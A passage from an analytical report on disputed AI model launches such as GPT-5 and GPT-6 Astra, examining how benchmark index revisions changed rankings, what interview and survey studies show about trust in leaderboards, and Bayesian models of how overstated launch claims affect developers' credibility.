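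So GPT-5 could be far better than GPT-4 but hardly better than what customers could already buy from other companies. A customer choosing a model in August 2025 had good reason to care more about how it compared with competitors. OpenAI had also led people to expect more than a model that was on trend, so if disappointed users had the wrong expectations, Altman had helped create them.

Critics also argued that the returns on AI research were diminishing. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* described a shift from "giant leaps to incremental gains" across the industry. Altman explained GPT-5's limits differently. According to Roytburg, he told reporters that OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. If so, GPT-5 was a model OpenAI could run for 700 million weekly users, and may have been well short of the best it could build. Outsiders couldn't test the models he meant, so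 his remark was weak evidence at the time.

Later results are better evidence, and they count against a general slowdown. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two years before, speeding up around April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year. It rose 19 points in under 17 months, from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is also about 14 points a year, so progress continued at its previous speed after GPT-5.

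It is still plausible that progress slowed for models that answer without extended reasoning, which improved by only 6 points a year on the same index. People who had expected OpenAI to keep producing leaps simply by training bigger models of this kind were right to revise their views, but not to conclude that AI as a whole was slowing down. Later progress also doesn't make Altman's promises about GPT-5 any more accurate, because they were about that particular model.

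### GPT-6 Astra on two indices

OpenAI subtitled Astra's launch page "A new generation of intelligence". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that the release came about a year after GPT-5 but only two months after GPT-5.6. Axios reported that OpenAI had built Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised processors. The new version number and the record training run suggested a large jump, but users would be comparing Astra with a two-month-old model.

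Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same rounded score on its Intelligence Index as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI included the unrounded scores in a table on its launch page, 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. Readers of the page could see both the claim of a new generation and a composite score that had barely changed.

By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra first on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, eight weeks of ordinary progress would add about 2 points, so Astra's 4-point gain over Sol was about twice the trend. The scores are uncertain, though. Epoch's 90% interval for o3 is about 3 points wide, and its early interval for Gemini 3 Pro was nearly 7. Astra was probably better than Sol on this measure, but its 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 was too small to show which of those two was better.

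Epoch and Artificial Analysis disagreed partly because they tested different things. Epoch, which also publishes scores by subject, gave Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis had removed its only competition mathematics test, AIME 2025, in January. On launch day its index contained no test purely of mathematics, so Astra's greatest strength had little effect on its score.

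They also combine results differently. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of scores. Epoch estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. With this formula, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark requires almost four times as much extra ability as going from 50% to 55%. In a weighted average the two improvements count the same. A plain average therefore understates progress on tests that models have nearly mastered, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

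Saturation can't explain the whole tie, because Astra did worse than Sol on some tests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported drops of 2 to 3 percentage points in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Astra also scored about 80 rating points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judges preferred Sol's work in about 61% of comparisons. The rating has no maximum, so saturation can't explain the drop.

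Artificial Analysis adapted GDPval-AA from one of OpenAI's datasets. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch omitted one of OpenAI's benchmarks of economically valuable work. The missing benchmark was probably GDPval, which is not in OpenAI's table. OpenAI may have left it out because the result was poor, but nobody outside the company has seen a result.

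### How the tie disappeared

By 9 September, two revisions of the Artificial Analysis index had removed the tie between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and put Astra 6 points ahead. The gap was still 6 points on 29 September, when Artificial Analysis placed the new GPT-6.1 Sol 5 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 point below Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a version history that shows how the revisions removed the tie.

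Artificial Analysis (2026) had set the launch-day weights in June, when it moved the index towards longer practical tasks. A small revision in August changed some of the grading but none of the weights. The table shows what the first two September revisions did to the weights of the tests for which the difference between Astra and Sol is known:

| Test | Astra compared with Sol | Weight on 3 September | Weight on 4 September | Weight by 9 September |
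|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (tasks from 44 occupations) | −80 rating points | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| τ³-Banking (customer support) | −2 to −3 points | 14% | 5% | removed |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | −2 to −3 points | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | −2 to −3 points | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +6 points | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience (accuracy) | +4 points | 8% | 10% | 10% |
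| AA-Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | +41 points | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | about +80 rating points | not included | 15% | 15% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | +5 points | not included | 10% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | +19 points | not included | not included | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows) | about +9 points | not included | not included | 5% |

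The four tests on which Astra had done worse than Sol made up 48% of the index on launch day, 30% the next day and 25% by 9 September. The listed tests on which Astra had done better rose from 24% of the index to 50% and then 65%.

Each test adds its weight times the difference in scores to Astra's lead. Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase ratings to the same 0-to-100 scale as the other scores by spreading 2,000 rating points over it, so a gap of 80 rating points counts as 4 points. If it converts GDPval-AA ratings the same way, the tests in the table give Astra a lead of about 1.2 points with the launch-day weights, 3.3 with the next version's weights and 5.8 with those of the version after that. Artificial Analysis reported leads of 0.3, about 4 and 6.

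This simple calculation leaves out the old Terminal-Bench and tests of physics and general science, for which Artificial Analysis gave no difference in its launch report, and it ignores some regrading. The match is still close enough to show that the changes to the index account for nearly all of the new lead, without any improvement in Astra. The lead also remained after two smaller revisions later in September, when Artificial Analysis replaced some of the AI models that judge answers and changed how it fits the ratings.

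Smaller revisions can matter too. Sol scored 59 at its launch in July and had 61 by the time Astra came out (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The August update probably explains part of the increase, although Artificial Analysis (2026) said most models had moved by less than a point. Someone comparing the two launch scores would have credited Astra with a 2-point gain over Sol, but the models scored the same on the same version of the test.

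A changed index may still be a better one. The old results were suspect on two of the four tests where Astra had lost ground. Artificial Analysis found errors in the answer key for the long-document test, and its scientific programming test had been failing correct programs that ran slowly. The new versions also agreed more closely with Epoch's separate index, where Astra scored ahead of Sol and about level with Fable 5.1. And Artificial Analysis had revised its index around a major launch before, introducing new versions on 5 and 6 August 2025, just before GPT-5 came out.

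The large cut in GDPval-AA's weight is harder to defend on these grounds. Artificial Analysis made GDPval-AA the most important test in the index in June, then halved its weight in September, the day after Astra did badly on it. The firm had also already published Astra's gain on AA-Briefcase when it added that test. This doesn't prove that it chose the weights to help Astra, since Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both beat Astra on AA-Briefcase. But even if the firm had planned the changes long before, it knew their effect when it made them, and readers can't tell how much that knowledge influenced the weights.

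In October, version 5 of the index dropped GDPval-AA, the scientific programming test and the long-document test. The customer-support test had already been removed, so the index no longer included any of the four tests on which Astra had fallen behind Sol. A new model may fail to improve on a test because the test is worn out or faulty, or because the model has actually got worse at something. Artificial Analysis still runs GDPval-AA outside the index, but anyone who looks only at the headline score would no longer notice if Astra's successors got worse at those tasks.

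### Different disappointments need different evidence

The promises for both models went beyond what the evidence supported. Version numbers add to this problem because people expect GPT-6 to improve on GPT-5 by as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4. GPT-5 came about 29 months after GPT-4, but GPT-6 came only 13 months after GPT-5. At a constant rate of progress, GPT-6 would therefore bring less than half the gain. Calling the same model GPT-5.7 would have disappointed fewer people, but it would also have attracted less attention.

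Small improvements disappoint people even when nobody has exaggerated them. Astra came out two months after Sol, too soon for most users to expect a dramatic difference, and at the highest setting it cost 75% more per task than Sol on launch day. It was better value for programming. On Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents, Astra scored 67, 2 points above Sol, and cost about the same per task because it used only a third as many tokens.

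A score can also stay nearly flat because the test leaves little room for improvement. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra improved on Sol by only 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond, where Sol had already scored 94.6%, but by 42 points on a set of scientific tasks at the command line, from 22.4% to 64.6%. Saturation doesn't explain the small gains on LifeSciBench, a biology test, where the score rose from 59.9% to 60.3%, or in medicinal chemistry, where it rose from 47.4% to 49.3%. Astra was not much better than Sol on these tests, however well it did at mathematics or on ARC Prize's puzzle games.

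Product faults, deliberate restrictions and default settings can all hide an improvement that the tests measured correctly. The GPT-5 router was one such fault. OpenAI got Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench by running it without its usual safeguards, but the released version refused to write exploits that demonstrate a security flaw. Customers also start with medium reasoning effort, at which Astra scores 52 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 5 points below its maximum, according to Artificial Analysis.

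## What do researchers and practitioners say about trust and fatigue?

Few researchers have asked whether the many disputed launches have made people tired of launches or stopped them from believing the rankings. The most direct evidence comes from interviews with eight computer scientists. Several surveys are much larger, but most of their questions are about AI in general rather than benchmarks or leaderboards.

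### Eight computer scientists on leaderboards

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) studied how eight computer scientists use leaderboards and how much they trust them. Three participants worked on natural language processing (NLP), the field closest to language models and their benchmarks. Two worked on human-computer interaction, two on computer systems and privacy, and one in another area. Five were PhD students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student.

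Pouya Sadeghi recruited them through the computer science department at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and through people who had already taken part. He knew some of the participants professionally. He conducted all the interviews, which lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and did all the coding (labelling passages of the transcripts by topic). The method he used treats coding as interpretation, so a single coder is acceptable, but nobody else checked his labels. Participants received a written summary of their own interview to correct.

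Seven of the eight participants chose models mainly on the advice of peers, and seven knew that companies can tailor a model to a fixed benchmark. All eight preferred leaderboards based on votes, such as Arena, to those based on fixed benchmarks. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs.

These majorities come from only eight people. Even if the eight had been a random sample of computer scientists, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. Sadeghi and colleagues accept that their results don't generalise.

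Five of the eight participants knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the interview. One researcher in human-computer interaction said of the rankings, "I've never checked it". The interviewer showed participants a short visual comparison of the two kinds of leaderboard, so some participants' preference for voting was close to a first impression. Votes were also easier to understand. One participant had no idea what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant. Another considered Arena more reliable because real users write the questions.

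Participants preferred votes but didn't necessarily trust them fully. Five knew that people can manipulate the voting, and one brought up the Llama 4 affair. The wish for cost figures has even less to do with trust, since academics have small budgets and a trustworthy ranking can still list models they can't afford. Artificial Analysis already publishes the cost per task of the models it tests, so some of the demand may come from people who don't know these figures exist.

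### Peers first, companies last

One NLP researcher said, "I trust peers even more than third-party companies, and then the company." Sadeghi and colleagues found the same order of trust in all four subfields. Participants discounted developers' claims because developers are advertising their own products, and one systems researcher wanted independent tests for that reason. Another participant attributed 90% of their model use to recommendations from people in the same lab, social media and individual experts.

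Putting peers' advice first is reasonable, because a colleague usually has nothing to sell and often knows what the other person needs the model for. But that advice may come from a leaderboard or a launch table, so rankings could influence people who never look at them. The interviews can't show how often this happens.

Several participants also waited before trying a new model, sometimes for weeks or months after it reached the top of a ranking. One waited "till other people start to use that". Waiting lets others find the faults first. Someone who waited two days to try GPT-5 would have avoided the broken router. But a month's wait may mean missing a short-lived model like GPT-6 Sol.

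Waiting could be a sign of weariness with launches, but the interviews also suggest that some people are content with the models they have. Participants often stuck with a model because it was good enough, and used it again in their next project. One mentioned that researchers still work with the Llama 1 and Llama 2 designs. People can therefore ignore a launch without feeling tired or deceived.

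### Distrusting rankings and using them anyway

The main conclusion of *The Trust Paradox* is that researchers practise "pragmatic skepticism", meaning they distrust rankings but still use them as a rough guide. One participant described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space". A prior is a starting assumption that later evidence can overturn.

There is no contradiction in what Sadeghi and colleagues call a paradox, because a ranking can be unreliable and still useful. Suppose someone has time to test only three of 20 models, and a ranking has the best model for their task in its top five 60% of the time. If they pick three of the top five at random, their chance of finding the best model is 0.6 × 3/5, or 36%. If they pick three of all 20 at random, it is 3/20, or 15%. Using the ranking more than doubles their chance, even though it leaves the best model out of its top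 five 40% of the time.

It is less clear how many of the participants were pragmatic sceptics. Sadeghi and colleagues give different counts in a chart and in their text:

| Attitude or habit | Participants, according to the chart | Participants, according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical about rankings | 6 | 8 |
| Believes there is no single best model | 6 | 8 |
| Chooses models by trial and error | 4 | 7 |
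| Uses leaderboards to narrow the choice | 3 | 8 |

The chart counts people whose interviews received a specific label, while the text describes broader themes that combine several labels. This may account for the differences, but the paper doesn't explain them.

The last row is the most important because it concerns the "pragmatic" half of the idea, that sceptical researchers still use rankings. If only three participants used leaderboards to narrow their choice, pragmatic scepticism describes those three well. The others may have been sceptical, but they mostly chose models without leaderboards.

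The interview itself may also have prompted some of the scepticism. The interviewer routinely asked participants whether they knew that small changes to the data or the ranking method can reorder the models. If they didn't, the interviewer explained the research and asked whether it changed their view. This is a fair way to learn how people react to the problem, but people who first had doubts after the explanation hadn't lost trust in rankings through experience. The published counts don't separate these doubts from older ones.

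### What practitioners said in 2024

In *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues found a similar mixture of use and doubt before most of the disputed launches. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product development or investment and three in policy. They recruited participants through their own contacts, recommendations and posts on LinkedIn and X. Several people coded the transcripts and discussed their disagreements, so the results depend less on one person's judgement than those of *The Trust Paradox*.

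All 19 participants used benchmarks to compare models with each other or with earlier versions. Few relied on the scores alone to make a final decision, especially outside research. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not much help in judging which of two people is healthier.

Low scores had more influence than high ones. When a score dropped, developers looked for a mistake, and one research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A high score was rarely enough to decide whether to release a model. This makes sense because a model that fails a simple test will probably fail at harder work too, but a model can pass because it has seen the questions or because the test is nothing like the job. One software developer, however, had never seen anyone launch or cancel a product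 because of a benchmark.

The list of codes counts 10 passages in which someone based a decision directly on a benchmark result, 14 in which a result influenced a decision and 2 in which it had no influence. These counts give only a rough idea of the balance because they are of passages rather than people, and some of the decisions were to drop a model. Still, they don't suggest that practitioners ignored benchmarks.

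A venture capitalist made the harshest remark in the study, that public benchmarking "has become like propaganda". He wanted to know which young companies would succeed, and benchmarks were never meant to predict that. At the other extreme, a PhD student said it would be impossible to work without benchmarks.

In research, a good benchmark score could be enough by itself. The leader of an AI team told Hardy and colleagues that a paper won't be published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. All three NLP researchers in *The Trust Paradox* said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best models, and one participant had been asked why they hadn't used a larger model, which they lacked the computing power to run. The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems reported no such pressure. So NLP researchers may cite a leaderboard to satisfy reviewers rather than because they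 trust the ranking.

More recent interviews with people who build products on language models produced similar results. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), six participants consulted benchmarks or leaderboards when they first chose a model, though one of the six, P10, found them "bordering on useless" for their own purposes. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, which gave them information about their own product that public rankings can't provide.

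These studies don't show whether trust fell between 2024 and 2026, because they covered different people in different jobs and asked different questions. But product developers already doubted benchmarks in September 2024, so the launches of Llama 4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra can't have created those doubts, though they may have strengthened them.

### How much evidence is there of fatigue?

There is much less evidence of fatigue than of distrust. In *The Trust Paradox*, one NLP researcher said that when a new model comes out, "everyone is like wow" and then they are disappointed, and that there is "always a hype". Sadeghi and colleagues correctly attribute this to one person in their results, but in their discussion they write that "participants described fatigue with the release-hype-disappointment cycle".

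The published results include only one researcher's remarks about reactions to launches, and those remarks don't quite show fatigue. The researcher described how other people react to a launch and plainly found it repetitive, but didn't say, in the published remarks, that they were tired of launches or trusted rankings less because of them. Other participants may have made similar remarks, but the transcripts are private. The chart counts 13 attitudes and habits, and fatigue isn't one of them.

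The interviewer had 19 main questions, none of them about how often companies release models. The closest was whether participants follow leaderboards over time and what they do when their model drops in the ranking. So the researcher probably brought up the cycle without prompting, which makes the remark more convincing than agreement with a leading question would be. Nobody asked the other seven participants about it, so their silence is weak evidence, and the number who are tired could be anything from none to eight.

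Sadeghi and colleagues write that the pace of releases "may be eroding" the credibility of leaderboards. They offer this as a suggestion for later research and did not measure it. Their interviews also can't show whether overstated launches have lowered trust.

Hardy and colleagues gave people a better opportunity to complain by ending their interviews with a question about participants' "biggest pet peeves or complaints with benchmarks". Their findings include complaints about irrelevant questions, contaminated data and tests that saturate too quickly, but none about tiredness with launches, and none of their 85 codes concerns it. This is mild evidence that fatigue was not a common complaint in September 2024, but it isn't evidence about the autumn of 2026, when releases were coming much faster.

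### What surveys of researchers measured

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. It received 475 responses, about two thirds of them from academics and a fifth from students. More than half of the respondents were in North America. AAAI gave no response rate, so readers can't tell how well the respondents represent the community.

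The survey asked respondents whether they agreed that "the lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems is impeding AI research progress." Of those who responded to the statement, 75% agreed, 8% disagreed and 17% did neither. When asked to name the biggest challenge in evaluation, 40% chose the lack of suitable methods. Unlike most survey results on "trust in AI", these answers are about evaluation, but they don't measure trust in rankings. A researcher could think the field's methods are poor and still believe that Arena counts its votes correctly. The criticism also covers researchers' own work, since 90% of respondents spent more than a tenth of their working time on evaluation.

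AAAI asked about hype separately. According to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 79% of respondents disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality, and 78% wanted the research community to organise fact-checking of claims about AI.

Only 36% of the survey's respondents, or about 171 people, chose to answer the questions on hype. People annoyed by hype were probably more likely to answer them. The share of all respondents who disagreed with the current perception would have been 28% if everyone who skipped the questions had accepted that perception, and 92% if they had all disagreed. The chapter acknowledges this bias but can't correct for it.

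The wording causes further problems. The statement about perception doesn't specify whose perception, or whether it is too high or too low, although Brooks's chapter reasonably takes the answers to mean too high. The next question, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", assumes that a mismatch exists and does harm. In response, 74% said that hype drives the direction of research, a figure that would probably have been lower if AAAI had first asked whether hype affects research at all.

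Both sets of respondents also answered before the best-known disputes. AAAI published the report in March 2025, a month before Llama 4 came out and five months before GPT-5. The respondents were judging the general excitement about AI, and no question covered launch fatigue.

### When a model doesn't feel like its score

A smaller survey came closer to measuring trust in benchmark scores. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try a model on their own tasks and judge it from experience. The researchers recruited 51 unpaid volunteers through social media such as X and Reddit. Nearly half were experts in AI or machine learning, nearly half had other technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI tools daily.

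Of those who answered, 86% had at some point come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The question didn't ask whether the model felt better or worse, so the figure doesn't show that scores are exaggerated. The question also covered any such experience, so someone surprised by one model in three years would answer yes, as would someone who sees a mismatch at every launch. People who test models are also the most likely to volunteer for a survey about testing them, and 82% of the respondents tested models.

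The volunteers most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their way of working and their preferred style. A benchmark could measure correctness perfectly and still miss both. The 86% is therefore weaker evidence of distrust, because people may accept that a score is accurate but not need what it measures.

Itzhak and colleagues tested this explanation with an experiment on programming questions. They invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer, rewrote the questions to suit each one, and had language models judge the answers from that user's point of view. In the beginner's comparison of GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, one model's win rate rose from 9% with the original questions to 94% with the rewritten ones. Rewriting the questions without personalising them left the win rate at 8%.

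The experiment used fictional users and non-human judges, so the size of the change may not carry over to real programmers. But it shows how two careful testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models even when neither they nor the developer misreported anything. It also helps explain why the participants in *The Trust Paradox* valued their own tests and the advice of colleagues who do similar work.

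### What surveys of developers measured

The largest surveys, run by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are often cited as evidence that trust in AI is falling. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reported that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI output in 2025, down from 43% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%. The 2025 survey ran from 29 May to 23 June and had 49,009 responses from 166 countries, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

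Developers distrusted the tools' output, which looks like pragmatic scepticism but is separate from distrust of leaderboards. ADTmag describes their main complaint as code that looks plausible, runs and still wastes their time. A developer can have that experience without ever seeing a leaderboard, or be happy with the code and still consider every leaderboard worthless.

A year later the result seemed to have reversed. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI output, which the company called a huge increase from 31% the year before. (The Decoder's figure for that year was 33%.) The new survey had 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 included an answer to a question about how far people trust what AI tools and agents produce for them at work. The answers were:

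| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI under any of these conditions. Nearly half of all respondents trust it only when they can easily check the result, which many people would call distrust. Counting only those who trust it "for many tasks" gives 23%. The 2025 figure was for people who trusted the accuracy of the output, so it isn't comparable with either number. Trust may have risen, but these figures can't be used to measure by how much.

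The samples aren't representative either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), which uses the survey to track adoption, warns that respondents choose to take part and may differ from developers in general. An open survey like this also has no meaningful response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

Stack Overflow's question about general attitudes is somewhat better for comparing years. The share of respondents who were positive about AI tools was over 70% in 2023 and 2024, 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. Opinion did not fall again in 2026, when releases were especially frequent, as it might have if the quick succession of launches had been wearing developers down. But people can like the tools and be sick of the announcements, and those who were fed up with AI may not have answered. Stack Overflow's *The results of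 the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users were positive, so the overall figure depends partly on how many daily users take part.

In the 2026 survey, 33% of respondents also said they were not happy at work, compared with 22% who were happy. The question was about work as a whole, so the result doesn't measure launch fatigue. Stack Overflow introduced it with sympathy for readers who feel "burnt out" or find it hard to keep up with new technology, but also mentioned layoffs and a weak job market, either of which could make programmers unhappy regardless of model launches.

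## Does repeated overstatement lower trust in rankings?

No survey seems to have tracked people's trust in AI rankings over a series of disputed launches. But we can work out how overstated claims should affect someone who reasons carefully, and then check whether people's behaviour fits.

### How much should an announcement persuade anyone?

Bayes' rule tells us how far new evidence should change a belief. Suppose 30% of launches are large advances and developers announce all of them as large advances. A developer also makes the same announcement for a fraction q of its ordinary launches. The probability that an announced advance is really large is then

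P(large | announced) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

If 30 of a developer's 100 launches are real advances and it overstates 90% of the other 70, it announces 30 real advances and 63 false ones, so 32% of the advances it announces are real. For a more careful developer that overstates only 20% of its ordinary launches, there are 14 false ones and the share is 68%.

Before any announcement, a reader should put the chance of a large advance at 30%. An announcement from the careful developer should more than double that chance, while one from the overstating developer should raise it only to 32%. If a developer exaggerates every time, its claims are worthless as evidence and the chance should stay at 30%. A reader who takes those claims as a sign that the model is bad has overcorrected.

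Frequent releases can make claims less believable even if developers are as honest as before. If companies release more minor updates, so that only 10% of launches are large advances, the careful developer's announcement is right 36% of the time. People who have grown more sceptical since 2024 may therefore be reacting partly to the number of releases.

### How does a reputation change?

Readers don't usually know whether a developer is the overstating type or the careful type. The overstating type makes a false claim at 90% of its ordinary launches and the careful type at 20%, so each claim that readers learn was false multiplies the odds of the overstating type by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If readers start with even odds, the odds are 4.5 to 1 after one false claim, a probability of 82%, and about 20 to 1 after two, or 95%.

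An honest description of an ordinary launch lowers the odds that the source is the overstating type. The careful type gives such a description 80% of the time and the overstating type 10% of the time, so the odds fall by a factor of 8.

| What the developer has done | Chance that it is the overstating type | Chance that its next announced advance is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 44% |
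| One false claim | 82% | 36% |
| Two false claims | 95% | 33% |
| Two false claims, then one modest and accurate announcement | 72% | 38% |
| Two false claims, then two modest and accurate announcements | 24% | 54% |

The second false claim does much less damage than the first, because readers have already stopped expecting much. In this model of reputation, a true claim of a large advance doesn't repair the developer's reputation, since honest developers and those that exaggerate would both have made it. To repair its reputation, the developer has to pass up a chance to exaggerate. OpenAI did so in a small way when it described GPT-6.1 Sol as "near-Astra", which conceded that the new model was weaker than one already on sale.

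These percentages depend on invented starting figures, and real developers don't come in two fixed types. They also change their behaviour in response to what people believe. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled this with a sender whose motives are uncertain to the receiver and who can become credible only by being reliable. *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper, describes Sobel's sender as either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy may tell the truth for a time to look like a friend. Sobel also worked out when it is best to "cash in" on that reputation.

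AI developers fall between friends and enemies in this sense, because they want customers to be satisfied but also to buy. Still, the theory suggests that a company would be most tempted to exaggerate when being believed matters most. OpenAI's record in September 2026 loosely fits this. Its claim that GPT-6 Astra was a "generational leap" was disputed within a day, while its claim about the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol held up. But two launches by one company are far too few to test the theory, and the claim about Sol was also much more specific, which made it easier to get right.

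A false claim is weaker evidence of bad intentions when honest developers also make mistakes. If the careful type wrongly announced a large advance at 45% of its ordinary launches, one false claim would raise the chance that a developer is the overstating type to only 67%. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to people whose inside information is sometimes wrong. They found that a dishonest insider could mislead the market repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", because each false announcement might have been an honest error. Reflection 70B's inflated scores came partly from a bug, so even a month of public investigation didn't establish whether anyone had meant to deceive.

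Readers may also disagree permanently. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) models people who are unsure about both the facts and the speaker's honesty. A dishonest speaker can then say what an honest one would have said if the facts were different, and people can still disagree however many messages they hear. With AI launches, someone who thinks AI is advancing quickly may find a bold claim plausible and its author honest, while someone who thinks progress has stalled may see the same claim as more hype. In the model, letting people check the facts doesn't solve the problem, but a speaker's concern for its reputation can limit it.

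### Why might distrust spread to rivals and leaderboards?

One company's false claims are evidence about another company only if the two are likely to behave alike. AI companies might, since they hire from each other, compete for the same customers and copy each other's launch tables. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a developer and its rival are the same type, meaning that both overstate or neither does. One false claim by the developer then raises the chance that the rival overstates from 50% to 69%, and lowers the chance that the rival's next announced advance is real from 44% to 39%.

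Tirole (1996) showed in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* how such a reputation can last. When people can see an individual's record only imperfectly, they judge that individual partly by the group, so new members can suffer for what earlier members did long after those members have left. This also weakens the reward for honesty, because people may not believe an honest newcomer anyway. After Reflection 70B, a small startup that had trained the best open model would probably have had a harder time convincing people of it.

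*Sustaining Group Reputation* reports a laboratory experiment in which players were paired with strangers in a trust game and knew only which group each partner belonged to. When players could share information about how a group's members had behaved, good behaviour tended to lead to better results later, and bad behaviour to worse ones. Unlike these players, buyers of AI models know which company made each model and can look up how its earlier claims turned out, so they have less reason to judge it by its industry. With the figures above, one modest and accurate announcement would cut the probability that the rival is the overstating type from 69% to 22%.

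A false statement on a company's own website isn't enough reason to distrust a leaderboard. A ranking is useful if better models tend to come out ahead, and the company's statement doesn't change that. Some disputes should even increase trust in the outside tester and its ranking. Artificial Analysis exposed the problem with Reflection 70B, and ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores.

A tester deserves some of the blame when it helped to produce a misleading result. Arena contributed to the misleading Llama 4 result because its rules allowed private testing and customised models. Epoch AI also shared the blame when it announced FrontierMath without naming OpenAI as the funder. In both cases, people learned something about how the tester worked as well as about the developer.

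Unproven accusations can spread distrust too. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) cite allegations that paraphrased test questions in Llama 4's training data had raised its scores, and write that these "illustrate how easily scores can be engineered". Meta had denied training on test sets, and the allegations can illustrate this only if they are true. A reader who counts them as a second proven offence, after the Arena affair, will think worse of Meta than the evidence justifies.

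### Experiments on false alarms and unreliable sources

The closest experimental research is about alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises studies in which frequent false alarms lowered operators' trust, slowed their reactions and made them less likely to respond. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. If the same effect applies to model launches, people who have seen several overstated launches will be slower to try the next model.

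Driving experiments have produced less consistent results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, and others in which the rate of false alarms made little difference. In its own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. One earlier study even found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real hazard. Similarly, a bad leaderboard can't directly mislead people who never look at leaderboards.

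The effect could be stronger for launch claims than for alarms. A driver who ignores a true warning may crash, so drivers have good reason to keep responding even after many false ones. Most people who ignore a true launch claim only miss a few weeks with a better model, and they can also learn about it from other sources, including colleagues who have tried it.

*Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* is more relevant to whether distrust spreads. When people rated the trustworthiness of search results, seeing false results didn't lower their trust in the accurate ones, but seeing a general warning did. In the third experiment, participants who saw a banner about the reputation of sources rated accurate results 2.47 on average, compared with 2.72 for those who saw no banner. Google's banner, which says only that results are changing quickly, had no effect. The 0.25-point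 drop is real but small, and the type of warning explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

If people treat rankings in the same way, a false launch claim does little to lower their trust in an accurate score beside it, and an article declaring that benchmarks are broken may lower it slightly more. But the experiment tested a brief encounter with unfamiliar search results, so it can't show how trust changes among people who watch the same few companies for three years.

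The wording of a claim may also affect trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a study of volcano warnings, cites earlier research to argue that people stop complying with alerts mainly when they treat them as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. Forecasters who are open about uncertainty can stay credible even when they are sometimes wrong. In a model launch, "a generational leap" is closer to a yes-or-no prediction. If the developer instead claims "about 4 points better than the last model, give or take 2", an outside test can disagree slightly without making the developer look dishonest.

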